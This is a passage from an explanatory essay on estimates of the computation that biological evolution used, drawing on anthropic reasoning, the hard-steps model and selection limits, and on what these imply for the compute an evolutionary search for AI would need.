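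The largest estimate counts the computation needed to simulate whole organisms and their surroundings, down to the molecules. In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the pseudonymous blogger Meandering Moose argued that a full count has to include all of this because neurons have no special status in evolution. During a person's lifetime, the brain's activity directly improves what that person knows. Natural selection, however, changes DNA, and an animal's neurons influence which DNA survives only through the animal's success at living and reproducing, which also depends on its heart, its gut and the weather.

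The blogger assumed 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for all other life and the environment, and one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. These multiply to 10^60 operations, but the post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt treat as a probable typo.

Even the corrected figure is poorly supported. The factor of 10^6 is a guess, and one operation per atom per second is far too few. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), so they would need at least 10^15 operations per atom per second, which would raise the total to 10^75 or more. The argument about DNA shows that Cotra counted only part of what evolution depended on. But an engineer doesn't have to reproduce everything that affected an animal's survival. For example, simulating the molecules of digestion adds nothing to the search if a rule of thumb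 can predict which animals starve.

### An estimate from sunlight

Counting animals and choosing a level of detail both involve a lot of guesswork, so the AI researcher Ege Erdil started from energy instead. His method, which Ahuja and Schmidt describe, uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. The minimum is

E = k × T × ln 2,

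where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.4×10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes at least 3×10^-23 joules. The Earth receives about 4×10^24 joules of sunlight a year, which could pay for about 10^47 erasures.

Erdil then made four reductions:

- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin rather than 3, so each erasure takes a hundred times as much energy (two orders of magnitude).
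- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (two to three orders).
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum (four to five orders).
- Most of the sunlight does nothing for evolution (two to three orders).

Together these remove between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, leaving between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

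This is a rough ceiling on how much computation the Earth's energy could have supported. It doesn't depend on how many worms there were or how their neurons work. But only the supply of sunlight and the correction for temperature are based on well-established physics. The other three reductions are judgements, and together they account for eight to eleven orders of magnitude.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to narrow the range by replacing Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human being. They divided the power a person uses by the FLOP/s of the person's brain to get the energy per FLOP, then converted the Earth's energy into FLOP at that rate. One version uses the energy of the brain alone and another the food energy of the whole body. A joule of sunlight falling on the Earth presumably does less computation on average than a joule in a person, so they treated the results, 6×10^40 FLOP for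 the brain and 2×10^40 for the whole body, as upper bounds. They recommended 2×10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses were lower, at about 9×10^37 and 2×10^37.

However, the human brain's efficiency can't explain why these figures are so much lower than Erdil's. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it spends 2×10^-14 joules on each FLOP. That is about seven million times Landauer's minimum for one erasure at 300 kelvin. Erdil had already allowed for a factor of 10^6 to 10^8 by assuming many erasures per FLOP and much waste. A billion years of sunlight is 4×10^33 joules, enough for 2×10^47 FLOP at the brain's efficiency. If between a thousandth and a hundredth of the sunlight counts, as Erdil assumed, the total is 2×10^44 to 2×10^45 FLOP, which agrees with his estimate.

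Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds are at least three orders of magnitude below that range, so they must depend on a further reduction that the text of their report doesn't describe. Without a reason for that reduction, 10^45 is the better of the two energy estimates.

Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so even a reliable figure for the energy evolution used would not set an upper limit on the energy needed to rerun it on a computer. A falling raindrop, for example, uses almost no energy to move the air aside, but a computer may need a great deal to calculate the airflow around it.

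### Why the totals are hard to compare

Some estimates use units other than FLOP. In *Natural Intelligence*, Lloyd and Reilly (2025) count "bio-ops", which are elementary molecular changes with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond or absorbing a photon during photosynthesis.

Their calculation also starts with sunlight. Of the 1.7×10^17 watts that reach the Earth, 10^16 to 10^17 are available to living things, and photosynthesis captures 1 to 3 percent of that. Life therefore runs on about 10^14 to 10^15 watts. Dividing this power by the energy of typical chemical bonds gives 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second, or 10^50 to 10^52 over the four billion years since life began.

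This total depends heavily on what is counted. Lloyd and Reilly compare their figure with the bounds in a 2025 paper by Philip Kurian. His lower bound, based on certain flashes of light in the fibres that give cells their shape, is ten orders of magnitude below theirs. His upper bound, which assumes that living things convert their entire mass into energy and use it all for computation, is eight to ten orders above.

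Yampolskiy collected several more estimates:

- About 10^12 generations have passed since life began, or roughly one a day. At a minute per generation, as in the toy robot search, that many would take nearly two million years however many chips were available.
- All the DNA on Earth comes to about 5×10^37 base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. If cells transcribed all of it at once, at 30 letters a second, they would perform about 10^39 operations a second. (Transcription is the copying of DNA into RNA, which cells use to make proteins.) In reality they transcribe only part of it at any time.
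- A calculation by a writer named Mahoney takes 10^31 cells, each with 10^6 base pairs, that divide about every 10^6 seconds. Over three billion years this comes to 10^48 copied letters. He put the total nearer 10^50 operations if it includes transcription and the making of proteins.

Mahoney's numbers also imply that about 10^42 cells have lived. Shulman and Bostrom cite a much lower count by Eric Baum, who very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed. Converting these counts of candidates into a total in FLOP would require multiplying them by the compute needed to test each one. For a bacterium, that could range from a few operations, if a simple formula predicts whether it survives, to an enormous number, if researchers simulate its chemistry.

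The table gives the main totals. Those in FLOP share a unit, but they still cover different parts of nature.

| Estimate | Method | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest models | 10^25 neurons for a billion years, at 1 FLOP/s each | 3×10^41 FLOP (their printed speed implies 3×10^38) |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | The same, at 1,000 FLOP/s each | 3×10^44 FLOP |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed models | The same, at about 10^10 FLOP/s each | 4×10^51 FLOP |
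| Cotra | 10^21 worm-like animals for 10^16 seconds, at 10^4 FLOP/s each | 10^41 FLOP |
| Commenter's variant of Cotra | The same animals, each with a graphics card for its surroundings | 10^48 FLOP |
| *Simplified bio-anchors*, *Homo sapiens* only | 10^11 individuals | 10^35 to 10^39 FLOP |
| Erdil | Energy of sunlight, with reductions from Landauer's limit | 10^45 FLOP |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Energy of sunlight, at the efficiency of the human body | 2×10^40 FLOP as an upper bound; best guess 2×10^37 |
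| Meandering Moose | 10^44 atoms, at one operation a second each | 10^60 operations |
| Lloyd and Reilly | Chemical changes in all living things | 10^50 to 10^52 bio-ops |
| Mahoney, in Yampolskiy | Letters of DNA copied in all cells | 10^48 copies |

There is no fixed rate for converting between these units. For the human brain, Cotra estimates 10^15 FLOP/s, while Lloyd and Reilly get about 10^19 bio-ops a second by counting the signalling molecules that pass between neurons. If they count each firing of a neuron or synapse as one operation, they get between 10^15 and 10^18. If they count only the information in the neurons' electrical pulses, they get a few times 10^12. These numbers could all be right, because they describe the same activity at different levels of detail.

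Nearly all of the 10^50 bio-ops went into photosynthesis, growth and repair. Lloyd and Reilly calculate that even in humans at most a few percent of bio-ops take place in the brain, and plants and bacteria have no neurons. The brain's rate of about 10,000 bio-ops per FLOP, which would turn 10^50 bio-ops into 10^46 FLOP, therefore can't be assumed to hold for the total. Nobody knows how much of the activity outside brains a simulation would have to include, or how many FLOP that would take.

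The estimates based on neuron counts are the closest equivalent to the compute that an outer loop training neural networks would use to run its candidates. Assuming fairly simple neurons, they range from 10^41 to 3×10^44 FLOP, excluding the compute needed to simulate the environment. The larger estimates matter only to the extent that intelligence depended on details of bodies, chemistry or surroundings that a simpler simulation would leave out. All these totals also cover only a single run of evolution, on a planet where it happened to produce intelligence.

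## Whether Earth's single success hides a higher cost

Every estimate of evolution's computation is based on a planet where intelligence evolved, because only such a planet has anyone to make the estimate. This observation selection effect could make the estimates too low. If evolution usually fails to produce intelligence, anyone repeating the process should expect many failures before a success, so they would probably need more computation than Earth's total.

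The expected cost of a rerun is the cost of one planet divided by the chance that one planet succeeds. Suppose that each planet takes Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, and that intelligence evolves on one in a thousand of the planets that get as far as neurons. The expected cost is then

10^41 FLOP ÷ 10^-3 = 10^44 FLOP.

Planets where life never starts add nothing to this total, because Cotra counts only the work of nervous systems.

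Earth's success alone doesn't show how small the chance of evolving human-level intelligence might be. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a universe where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one where only 1 in 10^1000 do. In both, everyone who investigates finds that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each in a numbered room. One of these people knows all this and discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

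Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were picked at random from all the observers in her reference class, the group she counts herself as belonging to. Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1 percent are. Finding herself in one of those ten rooms therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.

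Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before she sees her room number, she thinks tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the number cancels this out, and she ends up at even odds.

The choice between these rules greatly changes the expected compute for a rerun. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that every planet with neurons produces intelligence and that only one in a thousand does. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, all observers come from successful planets on either hypothesis, so the odds stay even and the expected compute is about 5×10^43 FLOP. Under SIA, the first hypothesis becomes a thousand times as likely as the second because it implies a thousand times as many civilisations, and the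 expected compute falls to about 2×10^41 FLOP.

SIA would support the case for rerunning evolution, but it has strange consequences. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if evidence favoured the 1-in-10^1000 hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, SIA would outweigh it. Under SIA, people who start out giving any nonzero chance to the existence of infinitely many observers like them must also become certain of it. Even SIA doesn't imply that intelligence evolves everywhere, because humans appeared late on their planet and see no aliens. Shulman and Bostrom think intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

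People who reject SIA need evidence that could have turned out differently, such as the existence of echolocation, since humans could have existed without bats. If echolocation evolves on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets like Earth, finding it here multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis over the first by a hundred. To learn about intelligence in the same way, researchers have to look at animals outside the human line of descent.

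### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can pass the mirror test for self-recognition.

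Human existence didn't depend on any of these animals becoming clever, so the selection effect can't explain why they did. If getting from a worm's nervous system to tool use took extraordinary luck, it probably wouldn't have happened several times. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this part of evolution was not exceedingly difficult.

The evidence doesn't cover what these animals inherited from their common ancestor. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the ancestor already had. Early nerve cells may likewise have had some obscure property that made all later brains possible, and that property could have been a fluke.

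It also doesn't cover the gap between a crow and a human. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems. Humans now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user, and every other hominid is extinct. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from doing so, most civilisations will be the only one on their planet, however easy the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence was. Crow and octopus brains may also work in ways that don't scale up, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards general AI.

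Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list three explanations that fit the animal evidence. The first is that human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from simple nervous systems, in which case one planet's worth of search is a reasonable estimate. The second is that the step from crows and chimpanzees to humans may be very improbable. The third is that the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, which evolution on most planets never produces. In either of the last two cases, rerunning evolution could take far more than 10^41 FLOP.

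### What the timing of evolution shows

Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the period in which Earth can support complex life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that such a late arrival suggests intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, people should expect to find themselves on a younger planet. It would be a coincidence if it usually took about as long as a planet stays habitable, since the pace of evolution has little to do with the ageing of stars. But if it usually takes far longer, nearly all planets become uninhabitable before it evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

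Carter's model assumes that intelligence requires several "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would take much longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within time T is proportional to T^n, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 2^6 = 64 times as likely. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that the same model describes cancer, which typically requires six or seven rare mutations in one cell.

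Robin Hanson used lock-picking to explain the model's oddest feature. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take from a hundredth of an hour to a hundred hours each. Most people fail, but we hear only from those who succeed. In their accounts, the harder locks all took roughly the same time, around 0.2 or 0.3 hours, and this would be so even if one of them normally took a million years. The times therefore help us guess how many hard locks there were, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how hard those locks were.

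On average, n hard steps divide the habitable period into n + 1 equal stretches, including the time left at the end. Hanson and colleagues put the period at 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion remaining, which gives 5.4/1.1 − 1, or about four hard steps. Using the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear instead gives about twelve. They chose six as a middle estimate and three to twelve as a plausible range. Shulman and Bostrom favour fewer than eight, because with seven hard steps only about 0.8^7, or 21 percent, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did.

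These counts depend on how long Earth will remain habitable. Carter first proposed one or two hard steps, when scientists expected the biosphere to last at least another four billion years. Later climate models reduced that estimate to about one billion, so Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) raised the count. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) supports a lower count, because a longer future implies fewer steps. If 1.9 billion years remain, the same formula gives about two. But fewer steps don't necessarily mean better odds, because a single step can be arbitrarily improbable.

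In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. They assumed that every order of magnitude of waiting time was equally likely, then updated on the dates of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. However, they proved that as the waiting times grow without limit, the probability of seeing Earth's dates levels off instead of falling to zero. Beyond some point, the dates can't be used to tell a long wait from a much longer one, so the estimate depends on the longest wait the researchers allowed for at the start.

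### Erdil's estimate of the correction

Ege Erdil used the hard-steps model to estimate how much compute the selection effect should add to a rerun. In the online discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he first suggested dividing the compute for a rerun by its chance of success, as in the calculation with a thousand planets. A commenter, whom Ahuja and Schmidt identify as John Schulman, replied that N separate runs are much less useful than one run N times as long.

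The T^n rule shows why. With six hard steps, twice as many planets make success twice as likely, while twice as much time makes it 64 times as likely. A planet that has completed three steps keeps them, whereas a new planet has to start again. (A larger population on one planet would help just as much as extra time if it sped up every step in proportion, so the waste comes from isolating the runs from one another.)

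Erdil took a rate of about one expanding civilisation per 10^20 planets from Hanson's work. If all those planets had neurons, running evolution separately on each would take 10^61 FLOP in total. On a single planet, evolution would have to run about 10^(20/n) times as long to raise a chance of 10^-20 to roughly even odds. The table applies this factor to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

| Hard steps | How many times longer the run must be | Total FLOP |
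| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 5×10^6 | 5×10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2×10^44 |
| 12 | 50 | 5×10^42 |

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil concluded the correction is at most about six orders of magnitude. That roughly matches the correction for three hard steps, the low end of Hanson's range. If there were only one or two hard steps, the correction would exceed that limit.

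The limit also depends on the steps being about equally hard. Suppose there are six, and five have average waiting times of only ten habitable periods. For the overall chance to be 10^-20, the sixth must take about 10^12 habitable periods on average, and the run must last about as long. The correction is then twelve orders of magnitude instead of three. The timing of evolution can't rule this out, because hard steps show about the same timing however hard they are. But the rate of one in 10^20 counts only civilisations that spread through space. If most don't spread, intelligence is less rare than that and the correction is smaller.

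Erdil also argued that there may be no correction. He thinks the abilities that matter for general intelligence may have evolved within the last 10 million years, while hard steps are typically hundreds of millions of years apart. With six hard steps in 5.4 billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than 10 million years is about 1 percent.

But this assumes that the last step became possible only when apes appeared. If the crucial change could have happened in many earlier animals, the wait was much longer than 10 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues measure the wait for intelligence from the origin of sexual reproduction, more than a billion years ago. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step has occurred since humans and chimpanzees split. Even one would make a rerun require vastly more compute, so a correction of zero is possible but far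 from established.

### Whether there were any hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) proposes that there were no hard steps. It examines five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as the model predicts, but the main reason for thinking them improbable is that each seems to have happened only once.

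Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that. Similar innovations may have evolved several times and left no trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Scientists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died out more than half a billion years ago, nobody would recognise their fossils as evidence of a separate origin. Alternatively, the first organisms to make a breakthrough may have filled the niche and kept later ones out.

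One explanation for the late arrival of humans is the slow build-up of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago. Humans therefore could not have lived during the first 91 percent of Earth's history, even if intelligence evolves easily.

If Mills and colleagues are right, most of the correction disappears, because a planet with the right conditions would usually succeed. But they don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and oxygen explains only why a step didn't happen earlier, not whether it was likely once there was enough oxygen. They suggest looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on other planets, since these would be common if the early steps are easy. That would be a good test of how rare complex life is, but it would help little in estimating how much compute an AI-GA needs, because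 an AI-GA doesn't have to repeat those steps.

### The stages an AI-GA would skip

An AI-GA starts with computers and neural networks, so it doesn't matter how lucky Earth was to get life, photosynthesis, complex cells or multicellular bodies. Shulman makes the same point about multicellularity. Suppose that neurons evolve on only one planet in 10^17, and that one in a thousand of those planets produces intelligence. The overall chance is then 10^-20, but separate reruns that start with neurons would still take 10^44 FLOP on average, as in the first calculation.

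Some luck early in evolution could still matter. Artificial neurons may lack whatever made early nervous systems extensible, although Shulman and Bostrom think this only somewhat plausible, given how well computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons. They also cite Eric Baum's argument that the organisation of the genome was a valuable product of early evolution, because it gave later evolution a good representation to work on. An AI-GA likewise needs a way of encoding candidates in which small changes are often useful. If such encodings are rare, its designers have to find one themselves or spend compute on a search for one.

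If the step from ape-level to human-level intelligence was the improbable one, an AI-GA that copied evolution would still have to get through it, even if it started with neural networks.

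## How much of evolution's search was unnecessary

An engineer who wanted intelligence would not search for it the way nature did. Natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, in populations as large as the food supply allows, and most of what it produced has little to do with thinking. An AI-GA could skip any unnecessary part of this search. But Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is about thirteen orders of magnitude more than Colossus 2 can do in a year, so nearly all of the search would have to be unnecessary to bring the total within that limit.

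### The proposed savings

Skipping cells and metabolism takes nothing off the 10^41 estimate, because estimates based on neurons already leave out bacteria and similar single-celled organisms. If the estimate included them, skipping them would be the largest reduction, because it would remove the most candidates. According to Shulman and Bostrom, about 5×10^30 of these organisms are alive today, compared with 10^19 insects.

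In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) recommended starting at about the same point, with the first large multicellular organisms, about a billion years ago. Using his own rough judgement of complexity, he chose this as the best compromise between the difficulty of programming the starting organisms and the time evolution took to get from them to humans. A later start takes less computation but builds in more assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

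Selecting directly for intelligence would also reduce the number of candidates needed. In nature, a bigger brain uses more energy and can delay maturity, so a cleverer animal may leave fewer young. Where most animals die early, few live long enough to benefit from learning. A lot of selection also goes into immune systems and parasites evolving against each other. Shulman and Bostrom put no number on this saving, but its possible size can be estimated with textbook population genetics. If a new mutation gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring than their rivals, it has a chance of about 2s of surviving its first few generations, and then takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. If a test of intelligence raised the advantage of a useful mutation from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, the mutation would take hold about a hundred times as often and spread a hundred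 times as fast. In a population of a million, spreading would take about 280 generations instead of 28,000.

Cotra suggested that less noisy fitness tests would help too. Animals survive partly by chance, so a mutation with a 1 percent advantage dies out about 98 times in 100 and has to arise about fifty times before it spreads. A perfectly reliable test would keep it the first time, but a more reliable test takes more tasks per candidate, which offsets part of the saving. The saving also can't simply be multiplied by the hundredfold saving from direct selection, since both come from making small advantages count for more.

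Smaller populations might save much more. Cotra pointed out that population size depends on how many animals a habitat can support, which has nothing to do with efficient search. If each possible one-letter change to a worm's DNA occurs once in a billion births, every such change would occur a trillion times per generation among 10^21 worms and ten times among 10^10. If only single changes matter, a population eleven orders of magnitude smaller would be enough.

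Some improvements, though, may need two changes at once, neither of them useful alone. A particular pair would occur once in 10^18 births, which is a thousand times per generation in the large population and almost never in the small one. The worms also belong to many species with different genes, so they weren't all repeating the same trials. Today's worms are not our ancestors, and a rerun could leave out every lineage that didn't lead to us, but only if its designers knew in advance which those were.

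Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Avoiding them would reduce the number of candidates but save little compute, because an embryo that dies before it has a brain adds nothing to a count of neural activity. Shulman and Bostrom mention a related inefficiency that probably matters more. Similar mutations often have similar effects, but natural selection doesn't exploit this. A search operator that learned from past mutations could propose better ones.

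The last saving comes from escaping local optima, which are designs that any small change makes worse, even though much better designs exist. Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers would notice when a search was stuck, and could make it explore more widely or give it a smoother series of tests. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe a standard model that shows how much getting stuck could matter. If each letter of a genome affects fitness independently, selection starting from a random genome always reaches the best possible one, after changing about three-quarters of the letters. If the effect of every letter depends on all the others, evolution stops after about ln(3L − 1) improvements, where L is the number of letters. For a bacterium with five million letters, that is about 17. Real organisms lie between these two cases.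 The saving has no fixed size, because a permanently stuck search would never finish.

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that these savings could total "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", but they did not try to add them up. They also wrote that as many as thirty orders of magnitude might be necessary, which is roughly the gap between the top of their range, 10^44 FLOP/s, and the fastest computer of 2012.

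Whether the search is affordable today depends heavily on whether 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude can be cut from it. Cutting five from 10^41 FLOP leaves 10^36, or about 70 million years of computing on Colossus 2. Cutting ten leaves about 700 years. Cutting 25 leaves 10^16 FLOP, which a human brain performs in about ten seconds, so a saving that large is believable only if the starting estimate is higher. With the most detailed neuron models, Shulman and Bostrom's factors give 4×10^51 FLOP, and cutting 25 orders of magnitude from that leaves 4×10^26, slightly below the largest known training run.

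### How much selection can learn

Another way to look for waste is to estimate how much information evolution had to find. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possibilities and so worth two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Much of that may be meaningless. Peck and Waxman note that small changes are usually harmful in at least 7 percent of the sequence. Simply counting the letters in that part gives 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 books, but they consider such counts unreliable. In the version of their model where evolution stops after 17 improvements, changing any letter is harmful even though nearly all the letters are still random.

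In 1999 the physicist David MacKay calculated how fast selection could add information in a simple model. Each genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles every generation, and only the fitter half survives to breed.

A random genome of G = 10,000 bits has 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2 = 50. If selection keeps the better half of the population, the survivors average about 5,040 good bits, because the upper half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the survivors reproduce sexually, mixing the parents' bits restores most of the variation, and the next round of selection adds another 30 or so. The gain per generation stays on the order of √G until few bad bits are left, and a large enough population gets close to 10,000 good bits in about 250 generations.

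Without sex, good mutations that arise in different individuals can't combine in one child. Selection can then act only on variation from new mutations, and the gain falls to about one bit per generation, so the same improvement takes about 5,000 generations. The gap widens with genome size, G. For the human genome, which has 6×10^9 bits, √G is about 77,000.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejects the faster rate because it assumes that fitness is the sum of the effects of separate bits. He argues that fitness is more like a product, since a chain of chemical reactions fails if a single enzyme doesn't work. His limit, which applies with or without sex, is about log2(n/2) bits per generation, where n is the average number of offspring per pair. That is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen, shared among all the organism's traits. He measures information in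 visible traits rather than in DNA, which makes the two limits hard to compare, and he concedes that his derivation is not a rigorous proof.

Worden concludes that the last two million years can have added very little to the design of the human brain. That period covers perhaps 100,000 generations, so at one bit per generation the total is at most 12 kilobytes. This suggests that an AI-GA that can already produce something like an ape needs few further changes, but those changes could still be very hard to find, and the limit doesn't measure how many failed attempts came before them.

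Later work suggests that Worden's limit is too strict for sexual species. Biologists had long known that the number of deaths selection needs to spread a gene variant corresponds to the information gained. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) notes that this relation fails with recombination, the mixing of parents' genes. An addendum to the online essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* also reports that a simple simulation of sexual reproduction did not match the essay's proposed limit on genetic information.

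Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size. C measures how unequally individuals reproduce, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection picks both parents. According to the paper, earlier limits were stricter because they ignored chance. When selection is weak, it acts mostly by slightly shifting the odds, which yields far more information for the same amount of unequal reproduction.

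The formula also limits how much information each evaluation can add. If an outer loop keeps the better half of its candidates, C is one bit, so with two parents per candidate it gains at most two bits for each candidate it tests. Filling the whole genome with useful information would take at least 3×10^9 tests. Even if each test lasted a human lifetime and took 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 3×10^33 FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. The bound therefore allows a very large saving in compute, although a real search would need many more tests than the minimum.

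It also shows that selection can do little with a 2026 budget. A search with 10^27 FLOP can run a thousand human-length lives, from which selection could gain at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. If the learner needs even a thousandth of the information in a genome, nearly all of that information would have to come from other sources, such as the designers, an operator that makes informed proposals, or the candidates' own learning in the inner loop.

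### A recipe instead of a finished brain

Cotra used the size of the genome to make a separate estimate, the genome anchor. It assumes a network that performs 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times her central figure for the brain, but has only 7.5×10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the genome. Each training example lasts between one and 32 years, and the number of examples grows with the number of parameters, as in her other estimates. The median result is about 3×10^33 FLOP, equivalent to about two billion examples of five years each. (It matches the minimum from Hledík and colleagues' formula only by coincidence, since the two calculations make different assumptions.)

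She doubted that researchers could build such a network soon. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with roughly 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. To design it, researchers would need to understand how a genome builds a brain, or invent something equally good. If this were easy, they would probably have done it already to save money. Even with a suitable design, gradient methods might not be able to search it.

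Cotra also checked the idea against what AI could do in 2020. Mice have about as much DNA as humans, and she thought that a network with a tenth of a mouse brain's capacity might learn new video games as well as a person. With a genome's worth of parameters and an hour of play per example, training it would take

10^11 FLOP/s × 3,600 s × 7.5×10^8 = 2.7×10^23 FLOP,

which would have cost about $2 million. Nobody had managed it, despite various attempts. Later successes don't do much to rescue the estimate, because the largest known training run used nearly 2,000 times as much compute. Cotra gave the genome anchor a 10 percent chance of being about right. She found it more plausible as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long-term tasks.

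*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives the biological argument for compact designs. Spiders hunt as soon as they hatch and colts walk within hours, so they can't have learned these skills from experience. Their brains must come with much of the right wiring. But a genome is too small to list every connection, so evolution had to find rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and suggests that having to compress the wiring favours general rules that help an animal learn quickly.

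Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that describing every connection in the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits, five or six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold. To test whether a small set of instructions can specify a working network, they used a small neural network as the "genome". Given the labels of two neurons in a larger network, it calculated how strongly to connect them. They trained the larger network for a few steps, fitted the genome to its connections, rebuilt the larger network from the genome, and repeated the process.

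A genome of about 2,000 parameters produced a network with 600,000 connections, a 322-fold compression. The network recognised 94 percent of handwritten digits before any further training, compared with about 98 percent for one trained in the usual way. Another network, compressed 92-fold, correctly classified 76 percent of small colour photographs, compared with 89 percent after full training.

The compression gave networks better starting scores, but they then improved at the usual rate. A network built from the digit genome learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random one, though parts of the photograph genome helped another network learn to read house numbers. These results show that compact recipes can hold useful abilities, but the method finds a recipe by training the large network over and over, so it provides no evidence that searching for recipes needs less compute.

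Evolution also had the advantage of the bottleneck, because it searched over genomes, so the estimate of 10^41 FLOP already includes that saving. An AI-GA that searched directly over every connection in a brain would lose it. A compact recipe can limit the number of candidates, but testing each one still requires running a full-sized brain.

### Whether engineers have already beaten evolution

DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached a top human level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra calculated that all animals together performed that much computation in less than a second of evolution. She argued that if engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny creatures like jellyfish.

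The comparison counts far more on evolution's side than on AlphaStar's. Evolution's second of compute went toward every ability of every animal alive, while AlphaStar's training went toward one game. AlphaStar used an architecture that had taken researchers decades to develop, and the total excludes the compute for their failed experiments. AlphaStar also began by imitating recorded human games, so it started with strategies that evolved brains had worked out.

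Evolution is also a doubtful comparison for AlphaStar's training, which produced skill at a game, something a person acquires in one lifetime. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, ten thousand hours of practice takes about 4×10^22 FLOP, somewhat less than AlphaStar's training. AlphaStar needed far more experience than a person does, about 10,000 lifetimes of it by Cotra's count. The person starts with an evolved brain, but AlphaStar is still a product of the inner loop, whereas evolution found a brain that can learn StarCraft, chess and cooking.

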